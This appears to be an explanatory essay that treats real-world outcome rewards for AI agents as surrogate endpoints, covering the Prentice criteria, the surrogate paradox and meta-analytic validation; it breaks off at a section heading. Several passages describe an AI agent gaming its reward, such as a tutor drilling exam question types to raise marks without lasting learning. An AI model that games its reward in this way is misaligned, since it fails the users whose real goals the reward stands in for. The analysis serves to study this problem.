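# Real-world outcomes as AI rewards, judged as surrogate endpoints

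## Grounded rewards and surrogate endpoints

A grounded reward is a training score for an AI agent based on what happens after the agent acts, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam mark or a shop's sales. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because the measure is available sooner. The first idea comes from computer science and the second from medical statistics, but both raise the question of whether the outcome people want improves when the measure does. Doctors and statisticians have studied this question for about forty years, partly because some drugs improved the measure but increased deaths among the patients taking them.

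### Reinforcement learning and human ratings

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, compares the method to operant conditioning in psychology: actions that lead to rewards become more frequent, and the agent learns not to repeat the others. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. In a language model the policy is the network itself, which turns the text so far into a choice of next word or next command. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward the agent can expect over the long run. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, a common definition is

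$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Because training aims at the sum, an agent can learn to take a loss now for a larger gain later, as a chess player does in sacrificing a pawn.

Someone has to choose the reward, and the training procedure doesn't check whether they chose well. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* is about the computer scientist Richard Sutton's hypothesis that anything people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the sum of some numerical reward. Even if the hypothesis is right, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, not which one to use.

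For chess the number is obvious: one for a win, nothing for a loss. For most of what people ask of a language model it isn't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the difficulty with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, put to two chatbots in February 2025. Which poem is better? There is no answer key, but most readers will have a preference, and developers found a way to train on preferences. They show people pairs of answers and record which one each person picks. They then fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores predict the picks. In the usual version the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

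$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Once the reward model fits the recorded choices well, it can score millions of answers that no person will read, and developers train the language model to score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Where a computer can check the work, such as whether code runs or fails, developers can use that check as the reward, without human raters.

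### The proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argued that AI should move much further in that direction. Silver is best known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Their paper is a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, models have already learned from most of the human-written material that could still improve them, or soon will have. In their view, further progress needs data that improves as the agent does, and the agent can produce such data by acting and observing the results. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated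 a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton want four changes made together. Agents should have one long stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's chatbots mostly handle short, separate conversations. Agents should also act directly on computers and instruments as well as through dialogue. They should plan by predicting the consequences of their own actions, and their rewards should come from those consequences. The change to rewards is the part that invites comparison with medicine.

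Silver and Sutton call the existing practice "human prejudgement". An expert rates a piece of health advice, a lesson or a suggested experiment, or picks the best of several, before anyone has followed the advice, sat through the lesson or run the experiment. Silver and Sutton object that this usually limits how well an agent can perform. Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar way of teaching verbs that works very well. If the rater thinks it looks odd and gives it a low score, training removes it from the policy, and the agent never learns that it worked because nobody measured the results.

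The argument is sound, although the ceiling is higher than it may first appear. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so the agent is limited by the best work its raters can appreciate, which is well above the best they can produce. The evidence that agents can exceed this limit by learning from consequences comes mostly from games and formal mathematics. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaZero, a self-taught successor to AlphaGo, which found new strategies in chess and Go that human players then adopted. In those settings the reward was the goal itself, since a game-playing agent is built only to win and a proof checker accepts only proofs that follow its rules. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing agents never made the leap from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. Their examples therefore support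 the claim that learning from consequences can surpass human judgement when the consequence that earns the reward is the one people want. They are not evidence about whether a heart rate or a sales figure meets that condition.

There is no shortage of candidate signals. Silver and Sutton's list includes cost, error rates, productivity, health metrics, climate metrics, profit, sales, exam results, visits, likes, income, pleasure and pain, and energy consumption. It is a mixed bag. People want relief from pain for its own sake; hardly anyone wants website visits except for what they lead to. Three examples get more detail:

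- A health assistant would turn a user's health goals into a reward that combines resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. Connected to the user's wearable devices, it could follow those signals for months and adjust its advice to long-term trends.
- A language tutor would use exam results as its reward, while it tracked the learner's gaps and changed its teaching over months or years.
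- A science agent with the goal of reducing global warming would take its reward from observed levels of carbon dioxide.

Grounded rewards can still come from people. Silver and Sutton count a user's report of how tasty a cake was, how tired a workout left them or how much a headache hurts as grounded. The test is whether the person has experienced the consequences before judging. An expert who marks a cake recipe after reading it has prejudged it, whereas someone who has eaten the cake is reporting a consequence. Similarly, a user who clicks "like" on a diet plan straight after reading it has prejudged the plan, but their account of how they feel three months into the diet is grounded. "Likes", which Silver and Sutton include in their list, could therefore be grounded or prejudged, depending on what the person has experienced before clicking.

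A single fixed reward signal would suit a general assistant poorly, since different users want different things. *Reward is enough* (2021), an earlier paper by Silver and colleagues, argued that maximising even one simple reward in a complex environment can demand many of the abilities people associate with intelligence. That argument doesn't establish that the agent would use those abilities for the user's purposes, so Silver and Sutton add a mechanism meant to steer it. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number, the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user asks for help with Spanish, it might return the user's Spanish exam results. The user's expressed satisfaction then adjusts the network, changing how it selects and weighs the signals.

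They describe this as optimisation on two levels, hence the name bi-level reward. In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable settings of the reward network and $r_\theta$ for the reward it produces. At the lower level the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the current reward:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(\text{signals}_t)\Big]$$

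The upper level searches for the settings $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ gets the best feedback from the user. The lower level runs constantly on measurements that are plentiful and easy to collect. This design is attractive because the upper level needs only occasional human input, so a little human data could guide a great deal of learning without supervision.

Silver and Sutton also present the scheme as a safety feature. If an agent were told to maximise paperclips, they argue, signs of human concern would change its reward before paperclip production used up the planet, much as managers revise a target when they notice staff gaming it. They don't guarantee that the correction will be complete, and Byrnes, in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, disputes that the proposal solves the problem at all. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that pursue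 goals on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that stop thinking in human terms may become harder to interpret. But they count the time that physical experience takes as a natural brake, since even a drug that an AI helped to design still has to go through lengthy trials.

Both men have since started companies to pursue learning from experience. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn. It aims to build what Google Cloud (2026), its infrastructure partner, calls a "superlearner" that needs no human data. Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Its goal, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, is an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human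 brain uses.

### Surrogate and true endpoints

Silver and Sutton count the slowness of real-world outcomes as a brake, but it also limits how much an agent can learn from them. If the outcome that matters takes ten years to appear, whoever trains the agent will want a measure that changes sooner. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades.

Patients take drugs for high blood pressure to avoid strokes, heart attacks and early death. These are the true endpoints, the outcomes that people care about in themselves. (Trial guidelines also call them target outcomes.) But strokes are rare in any one year, so a trial that counts them has to follow a great many people for a long time. Blood pressure responds within weeks, so a trial can measure it instead, as a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara,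 Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial that measured the average change in daytime systolic pressure two months after patients entered it. This was a surrogate for four outcomes: stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death from any cause. Similarly, some cancer trials measure whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer.

Estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease area and how strictly a surrogate is defined. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, and are sometimes used for ethical reasons as well. But they leave it uncertain whether the treatment helps patients, and small, short trials miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Patients may not know about any of this. One item in the eleven-item reporting checklist by Manyara and colleagues covers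 informing participants that the trial relies on a surrogate. They searched for a published trial report that did this effectively and found none.

They define a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions, or survives". Researchers must also expect it, based on scientific evidence, to predict a treatment's actual benefit or harm to the patient.

The first part shows that some grounded rewards are not surrogates. A patient's own report of headache pain directly measures how that patient feels. If the user wants only relief tonight, a reward based on that report is as close to the true endpoint as possible. If the user wants fewer headaches over the coming year, the same report is a surrogate.

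The second part requires more than Silver and Sutton do. For a reward to count as grounded, they require the signal to come from the environment after the agent has acted. This rules out guesses about consequences, but it doesn't require evidence that changing the signal will change what the user cares about. Heart rate can be the wrong thing to reward even if a wristwatch measures it perfectly. A correlation between the signal and the outcome across a population isn't enough either. Fitter people tend to have lower resting heart rates, but whoever trains the agent needs to know what happens to a person's health when the agent tries to lower their heart rate.

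### Matching the two

The terms of the clinical trial carry over to the training of an agent fairly directly.

| Clinical trial | Training an agent | Example: the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Policy | The assistant's way of choosing advice |
| Trial of a new treatment against the old one | One change of policy | The assistant after an update, against the assistant before it |
| Surrogate endpoint | Reward | A score from heart rate, sleep and activity |
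| True endpoint (patient benefit) | What the user wants | Good health over many years |

A treatment corresponds to a whole policy, and one tablet corresponds to a single piece of advice. This is because treatments, like an agent's policy, are often rules for what to do in each situation. For example, a doctor might follow the rule "Start on a low dose and double it if the pressure is still high after a month."

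The comparison becomes useful in the second row. Suppose a company gives the updated assistant to a randomly chosen half of its users and leaves the other half with the old one. $\Delta S$ is the difference in average reward between the two groups, and $\Delta T$ is the difference in what users actually wanted, perhaps years of good health. The company sees $\Delta S$ within weeks but may not see $\Delta T$ for a decade, if it measures it at all. A drug regulator is in the same position when a trial uses a surrogate endpoint. Both need to know how much they can infer about $\Delta T$ from $\Delta S$.

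The analogy with surrogate endpoints is weaker for some rewards. A heart patient clearly wants to avoid a stroke, but a user who asks an agent to "improve my fitness" could want a faster run or a smaller waist, and may not have decided which. The analogy is weakest for the climate agent. There is only one atmosphere, so no control group can go without the agent's policy, and the carbon dioxide level also depends on everything else people burn.

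The main mismatch is that an agent is trained to raise its reward, whereas a drug's effects do not depend on the surrogate chosen for the trial. A blood pressure tablet would have the same effects if the trial measured cholesterol instead. Training makes many small changes to an agent's policy and favours those that raise the reward, however they do so. An AI language tutor can earn the same reward for higher exam marks by teaching Spanish or by drilling the question types that examiners like to set. Training can therefore favour changes that raise the reward without the benefit. Drug companies also search, more slowly, when they pick the candidate compound that lowers blood pressure most. But the molecule then stays fixed for the whole trial and for every patient who takes it afterwards, while the agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind would keep learning for as long as people used them.

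## The Prentice criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal account of when researchers can draw conclusions about $\Delta T$ from $\Delta S$ in a trial. At the time, researchers used the word "surrogate" loosely. One definition was an endpoint "sufficiently well correlated" with the true one, and another was any endpoint measured in its place. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed keeping the word for measures that can replace the true endpoint in testing whether the treatments differ at all.

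Statisticians test whether a treatment works by starting from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference. If the trial's results would be very unlikely under that assumption, they reject it. Under Prentice's definition, $S$ is a surrogate for $T$ if a test of "no effect on $S$" is also a valid test of "no effect on $T$". Prentice considered also requiring the effect on $S$ to indicate the size of the effect on $T$, but chose the yes-or-no version because researchers could apply it more easily.

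The definition always refers to particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when a trial compares two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when it compares drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, an exam mark or a heart rate can be a valid surrogate only for a given set of policies.

### The conditions in symbols

Checking the definition directly would take many trials, because it concerns whether two tests agree. Prentice therefore derived conditions that researchers can examine within one trial. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write them as four statements, where $Z$ is the treatment and $f(T \mid Z)$ is the distribution of the true endpoint $T$ among patients who received treatment $Z$.

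| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$ | The treatment affects the true endpoint |
| $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$ | The treatment affects the surrogate |
| $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$ | The surrogate predicts the true endpoint |
| $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$ | Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds nothing to the prediction |

The condition in the bottom row is the Prentice criterion. Statisticians also write it as $T \perp Z \mid S$, meaning that $T$ is independent of $Z$ given $S$. Two patients with the same surrogate value must have the same risk of death, even if one took the drug and the other took a placebo.

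Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give a short proof of why this works when $T$ is a yes-or-no outcome such as death. The death rate in a treatment group is the risk at each level of the surrogate, weighted by the share of patients at that level:

$$P(T=1 \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z)\, P(S=s \mid Z)$$

If the criterion holds, $Z$ drops out of the first factor. The treatment can then change the death rate only by moving patients between levels of the surrogate. If it moves nobody, the death rate stays the same, so any treatment that affects $T$ must also affect $S$.

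That is only half of what a trial needs. Someone who runs a trial on a surrogate wants to reason in the other direction, from a better surrogate to a better outcome, and Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, asks how far that inference is justified. For a surrogate with two levels it follows easily. Under the criterion, the treatment's effect on deaths is a product:

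$$\Delta T = \big[P(T=1 \mid S=1) - P(T=1 \mid S=0)\big] \times \Delta S$$

So long as the surrogate predicts death at all, the bracket isn't zero, and any effect on $S$ brings an effect on $T$.

When a surrogate has three or more levels, changes in it can have effects on the outcome that cancel. Buyse and Molenberghs construct a data set in which the risk of the bad outcome is 20%, 50% and 80% at the three levels of the surrogate. The treatment cuts the share of patients at the middle level from 60% to 20% and moves equal numbers to the top and bottom levels. The surrogate has changed a great deal and the criterion holds, yet 56% of patients have the bad outcome in both groups. Prentice assumed that such exact cancellation does not occur, and thought this assumption would usually do no harm. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation can happen in many ways when a reward has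 many levels.

### A worked example

Suppose a treatment raises the share of patients with a good surrogate from 50% to 80%. Patients with a good surrogate have a 5% risk of death, and the others have a 15% risk. A second treatment has the same effect on the surrogate but is also toxic, which adds 4 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death.

| | Control | Treatment | Toxic treatment |
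|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a good surrogate | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Death risk with a good surrogate | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Death risk with a poor surrogate | 15% | 15% | 19% |
| Death risk overall | 10% | 7% | 11% |

The overall risk under the first treatment is $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 7\%$. The criterion holds because patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk whether or not they took the drug. The toxic treatment raises the risk at each surrogate value (9% against 5%, and 19% against 15%), so the criterion fails. Deaths rise to 11% even though the surrogate improves as much as it did under the first treatment. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

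A surrogate can fail the criterion and still correctly indicate whether a drug helps or harms patients. If the toxicity added only 1 percentage point to the death rate, deaths would fall from 10% to 8% and patients would be better off with the drug. It would still fail the criterion, because some of the drug's effect on deaths bypasses the surrogate. It would also fail if the drug had a benefit that the surrogate didn't capture.

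Prentice found such bypasses in several surrogates that researchers were considering in the 1980s. One, in cancer trials, was whether a patient's tumour disappeared completely. A drug with life-threatening side effects would violate the criterion, as in the table. So would a drug that shrank more tumours without eliminating them, because its patients might live longer but still count as failures. A surrogate with more categories could account for partial shrinkage but not for the side effects.

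For trials of breast cancer screening, the candidate surrogate was a diagnosis of advanced cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It also has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women have the same risk after the diagnosis. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement tends to make the second harder to meet.

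Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often any measure would qualify. His example was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all differed between the two groups, but deaths from heart disease did not differ as expected. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit, and may never undo the damage done while it was high.

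### The proportion of treatment effect explained

Since few surrogates will capture the whole effect of a treatment, Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of it they capture. They estimate the treatment's effect on $T$ twice, first as it stands ($\beta$) and then after adjusting for the surrogate ($\beta_S$), which amounts to comparing patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is

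$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If the criterion holds, $\beta_S$ is zero and the proportion is 1. If adjustment makes no difference, the proportion is 0. But despite its name, this isn't a true proportion, as the worked example shows when the size of the bypassing effect varies:

| Effect on deaths that bypasses the surrogate ($\beta_S$) | Total effect on deaths ($\beta$) | Proportion explained |
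|---|---|---|
| None | −3 points | 1 |
| 3 points fewer | −6 points | 0.5 |
| 1 point more | −2 points | 1.5 |
| 3 points more | 0 | Undefined |
| 4 points more | +1 point | −3 |

The measure stays between 0 and 1 when the treatment's effect through the surrogate and its effect by other routes run in the same direction. If the treatment helps through the surrogate but harms by another route, which is when a surrogate is most dangerous, the measure falls outside that range, and a value such as 150% is hard to interpret.

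Buyse and Molenberghs found a related problem in endpoints that follow a bell curve. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the treatment's effects on $S$ and $T$ in standardised units, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $S$ and $T$ among patients on the same treatment, then

$$PE = \rho\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Although the correlation can't exceed 1, the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ can take any value. The formula also combines how well the surrogate predicts each patient's outcome with how the two treatment effects compare in size. Buyse and Molenberghs recommended reporting these separately, which led to methods for validating surrogates across many trials.

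The estimates are also very imprecise. Freedman and colleagues used data from a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over about seven years, 8.8% of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% of those on the drug. Adjusting for cholesterol levels measured after one year halved the drug's estimated effect, so the proportion explained was 0.50. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.07 to 5.91.

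Buyse and Molenberghs got a similar result from a trial of interferon in 190 patients with an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. They asked whether losing two lines on the eye chart by six months could replace losing three lines by one year. Patients with the early loss had about 19 times the odds of the later loss compared with patients without it, and interferon, which was harmful, raised the odds of both by almost the same factor. But the proportion explained was only 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Ten times as many patients would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75.

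The intervals are wide because $\beta$ is in the denominator, and dividing by a small, uncertain number makes the result very uncertain. Freedman and colleagues calculated that the treatment's effect on $T$ should be at least four times its standard error. In the cholestyramine trial, it was just over twice. With an effect four times its standard error, researchers would have up to a 92% chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half the effect. Even with an effect eight times its standard error, they would have at most a 73% chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters.

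### Why the criterion is hard to establish

Researchers test the criterion by looking for an effect of treatment that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. Such an effect is good evidence against the surrogate. If researchers don't find one, either there is no such effect or the trial was too small to detect it, so a surrogate passes more easily when they collect less data. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that the criteria can rule out poor surrogates but can never validate a good one.

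Researchers do treat such null results as proof. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* examines whether relapse or death within two or three years could stand in for survival at five years. After adjusting for whether a patient had relapsed or died early, the researchers found no significant effect of treatment on survival (every p-value was above 0.10) and declared the criterion satisfied.

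A good surrogate can also fail the Prentice criteria because of the statistical model. Callegaro and Tibaldi (2019), in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, simulated vaccine trials in which an immune response accounted for all of the vaccine's protection. When the vaccine was 96% effective, this perfect surrogate passed only 66% of the time under the standard model. The model used the wrong shape for the relation between immune response and infection, so the misfit appeared as an effect of the vaccine. Adding a squared term raised the pass rate to 96%.

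Researchers also need a trial in which the treatment clearly affected $T$. Such trials are slow and expensive, which is why people wanted a surrogate. After running one, researchers know that treatment's effect on $T$ and no longer need the surrogate for it. They hope to use the surrogate for the next treatment, but Buyse and Molenberghs warn that even a formally validated surrogate is open to question if the new treatment works by a different mechanism.

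Common causes of $S$ and $T$ create a subtler problem. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value can still differ. Suppose half the patients are robust and half are frail. Without treatment, the robust patients have a good surrogate and a 5% risk of death, while the frail patients have a poor surrogate and a 15% risk. The treatment gives three fifths of the frail patients a good surrogate, which lowers those patients' risk to 10%, and has no other effect on deaths.

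Of every 100 treated patients, 80 now have a good surrogate, 50 of them robust and 30 frail. Their average risk is 6.9%, compared with 5% for untreated patients with a good surrogate, so the criterion fails even though nothing bypasses the surrogate. A common cause can also hide a real bypass. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) includes a proof that the absence of a bypass guarantees the criterion only if there are also no unmeasured common causes.

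One remedy is to adjust for patients' characteristics at the start of the trial as well as for the surrogate. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) uses this version of the criterion, $T \perp Z \mid S, X$, where $X$ stands for those characteristics. If doctors had recorded who was frail, they could have seen that robust patients with a good surrogate had a 5% risk in both groups. This adjustment works only for causes that were measured.

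### Principal stratification

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different comparison in 2002. They imagined that each patient has two potential surrogate values, $S(0)$ without the treatment and $S(1)$ with it, and grouped patients by the pair. In the frailty example, 50 of every 100 patients would have a good surrogate value with or without the treatment, 20 would have a poor one in both cases, and 30 would have a good one only with the treatment. These groups, called principal strata, don't depend on which treatment a patient actually gets, so randomisation balances them.

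In *Hard, harder, hardest*, Wolfson and Henn (2014) write that for a good surrogate on this approach, the treatment should have little or no effect on $T$ in strata where $S(0) = S(1)$, and some effect where the two values differ. The surrogate in the frailty example passes, because risk changes only for the 30 patients whose surrogate changes. It fails with the toxic drug, which raises risk by 4 points even in patients whose surrogate stays the same.

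Nobody can observe the same patient's surrogate both with treatment, $S(1)$, and without it, $S(0)$. A treated patient with a good surrogate value might have had one without treatment. Wolfson and Henn show that even an infinitely large trial couldn't sort patients into strata without further assumptions, which are usually strong and untestable. It helps if every patient would have the same value without treatment, as with the blood level of a drug by-product that the body doesn't make. Then $S(0)$ is known for everyone, but $S(1)$ remains unknown in the control group.

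Meeting a criterion also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate is useful. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) cites counterexamples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who described one surrogate that meets the principal stratification criterion but is useless for predicting the treatment's effect on the outcome, and another that predicts the effect reliably but fails the criterion.

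### A tutor rewarded for exam scores

Suppose a company updates its AI Spanish tutor and gives the new version to a randomly chosen half of its learners. $Z$ is the version, $S$ is the learner's mark in an end-of-year exam, and $T$ is how well the learner can use Spanish two years later. Under the Prentice criterion, learners with the same mark must have the same average and spread of $T$, whichever version they used.

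The mark doesn't cause lasting knowledge. What the learner knows on the day of the exam affects both the mark and what they can do later. This isn't a problem in itself, since, as MacCormick and colleagues note, a surrogate need not lie on the causal path. But the mark then has to reflect every difference between the two versions that matters for later ability. In practice, this would mean that:

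- Whatever raises marks also raises lasting knowledge, by as much as a higher mark normally implies. Drilling the examiners' favourite question types breaks this condition.
- Whatever builds lasting knowledge shows up in the mark. Conversation practice may not, if the exam is written.
- Learners with the same mark forget at the same rate. They may not if one version had them cram in the last week and the other spread their revision over the year.
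- The tutor has no other effect on what learners do after the exam. A version that pushed them so hard that they never opened a Spanish book again would be the equivalent of the toxic drug.

Even an honest exam would fail the criterion if luck affected the marks. Suppose the average mark is 60 with the old version and 70 with the new one, and a fifth of the variation in marks within each group is luck. A learner who scores 70 with the old version is well above average for that group, so they have probably been a little lucky, and the best estimate of their true level is 68. For a learner who scores 70 with the new version, the best estimate is 70. Freedman and colleagues noticed the same effect with cholesterol, which varies so much within one person that adjusting for a single reading can't remove the whole treatment effect.

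This kind of failure is fairly harmless, because the version with the better marks did teach more. The company should worry about a gap in the other direction. It could test both groups again after two years and compare learners who had the same exam mark and starting level of Spanish. If those taught by the new version remembered less, the most likely explanation would be that the update had raised marks partly in ways that didn't last. If the company found no gap, it would still need to check whether it had tested enough learners to detect one.

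## Validation across many trials

One trial gives one value of $\Delta S$ and one of $\Delta T$, which isn't enough to tell how the two effects vary together. After criticising the proportion explained, Buyse and Molenberghs suggested reporting the ratio $\Delta T / \Delta S$ instead. But using that ratio to predict the result of a new trial assumes that the new trial will fall on a straight line drawn from zero through a single point. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000), Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues took many trials that had measured both endpoints and checked whether larger effects on the surrogate went with larger effects on the true endpoint.

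*Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* explains that an ordinary meta-analysis combines trials to estimate a treatment's effect more precisely, so differences between trials are mostly a nuisance. Validating a surrogate requires those differences, because they show how $\Delta T$ varies with $\Delta S$. If every trial had the same $\Delta S$ and the same $\Delta T$, a hundred trials would give only one point on a plot of $\Delta T$ against $\Delta S$.

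### The two-stage method

The method starts from the records of individual patients. In the first stage, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on each endpoint in every trial. For patient $j$ in trial $i$,

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

$Z_{ij}$ is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for a control. The $\mu$ terms are the control group's averages, so $\alpha_i$ is the trial's $\Delta S$ and $\beta_i$ is its $\Delta T$. The $\varepsilon$ terms are each patient's deviations from their own group's averages. The squared correlation between $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ is the individual-level $R^2$, which measures how well the surrogate predicts the true endpoint among patients in the same trial on the same treatment.

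In the second stage, each trial becomes a data point. The model assumes that the pairs $(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$ come from a joint bell-shaped distribution, in which effects on $S$ have variance $d_{aa}$, effects on $T$ have variance $d_{bb}$, and the covariance between them is $d_{ab}$. The trial-level $R^2$ is then

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\, d_{bb}}$$

At 1, a treatment's effect on $S$ determines its effect on $T$ exactly. At 0, it gives no help in predicting it. The model also gives a prediction for a new trial that has measured only the surrogate. If the new treatment's effect on $S$ is $\alpha_0$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the average effects in the earlier trials, then the expected effect on $T$ is

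$$\beta + \frac{d_{ab}}{d_{aa}}(\alpha_0 - \alpha), \quad \text{with variance } d_{bb}\,(1 - R^2_{\text{trial}})$$

Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid if both values of $R^2$ are "sufficiently close to one", without fixing a cut-off.

Sampling error complicates the second stage, because researchers have only estimates of $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, and both estimates come from the same patients. If the treatment group in a small trial happens to be healthier than the control group, it will probably have better surrogate values and fewer deaths even if the drug does nothing. Across many small trials, these chance differences make the estimated effects correlate even when the true effects are unrelated. One remedy is to fit a random-effects model to all the patients at once, which separates real variation between trials from noise.

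That model needs many trials with varied effects. In simulations, the fitting procedure always reached an answer with 50 trials whose effects differed widely, but only 44% of the time with ten trials whose effects differed little.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials that compared two drug combinations in 1,194 women with advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true endpoint was survival. Because four trials are too few, they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients. The individual-level $R^2$ was 0.89 and the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.94. The trial-level figure comes from the simpler calculation, which doesn't remove shared noise, and that noise could be large because some hospitals had only a few patients. The random-effects model gave a similar value,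 0.95, but with a standard error nearly six times as large. They accepted the surrogate, but noted that it would save little time because most of the women died within a year of progression.

They also reanalysed the interferon trial in eye disease, where the estimate of the proportion explained had been too imprecise to interpret. They used the 36 treatment centres as units and found a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.69 and an individual-level $R^2$ of 0.48. They concluded that eyesight at six months was a poor surrogate for eyesight at one year.

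### When a surrogate predicts for patients but not for treatments

The two levels can give completely different results. Each of the invented trials below tests a different drug. In every control group, 40% of patients have a good surrogate value and a 10% risk of death. The other 60% have a 30% risk, so the overall risk is 22%.

| Trial | Treated patients with a good surrogate | Death risk, good surrogate | Death risk, poor surrogate | Death risk, all treated | Change in deaths |
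|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 8% | 28% | 18% | −4 points |
| B | 60% | 15% | 35% | 23% | +1 point |
| C | 70% | 14% | 34% | 20% | −2 points |
| D | 80% | 15% | 35% | 19% | −3 points |
| E | 90% | 18% | 38% | 20% | −2 points |

In every group, treated or not, patients with a poor surrogate have a risk of death 20 points higher than patients with a good one, so a doctor could use the surrogate to judge a patient's prognosis. Across the trials, however, the correlation between the two columns of effects is exactly zero, and so is the trial-level $R^2$. The drug in trial A improved the surrogate least and prevented the most deaths. Applying the 20-point gap to treatments would have predicted a fall in deaths of 2 points in trial A and 10 points in trial E.

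Breast cancer patients who take drugs before surgery have a pathological complete response if the tissue the surgeon removes contains no remaining cancer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis by Cortazar and colleagues of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response relapsed, progressed or died at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But the trial-level $R^2$ was only 0.03 (confidence interval 0 to 0.25). The trials were few and compared very different treatments in mixed types of breast cancer, so a link may exist in some narrower group. Still, they give no reason to expect that a drug that produces more complete responses will keep more patients free of cancer.

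Buyse and colleagues offer three explanations for such a gap. Two of them, bypasses and common causes, also cause trouble for the Prentice criterion. They consider the third most important, which is that doctors change treatment in response to the surrogate. If a patient does not have a complete response, the doctor may prescribe stronger treatment after surgery. Patients on the less effective drug then get more of this rescue treatment, and the difference in survival shrinks or disappears, even when the surrogate is on the causal path.

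Researchers often pick a surrogate by looking for the early measure that best predicts the late outcome. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that this can favour a measure that predicts well for reasons the treatment doesn't affect.

### The surrogate threshold effect

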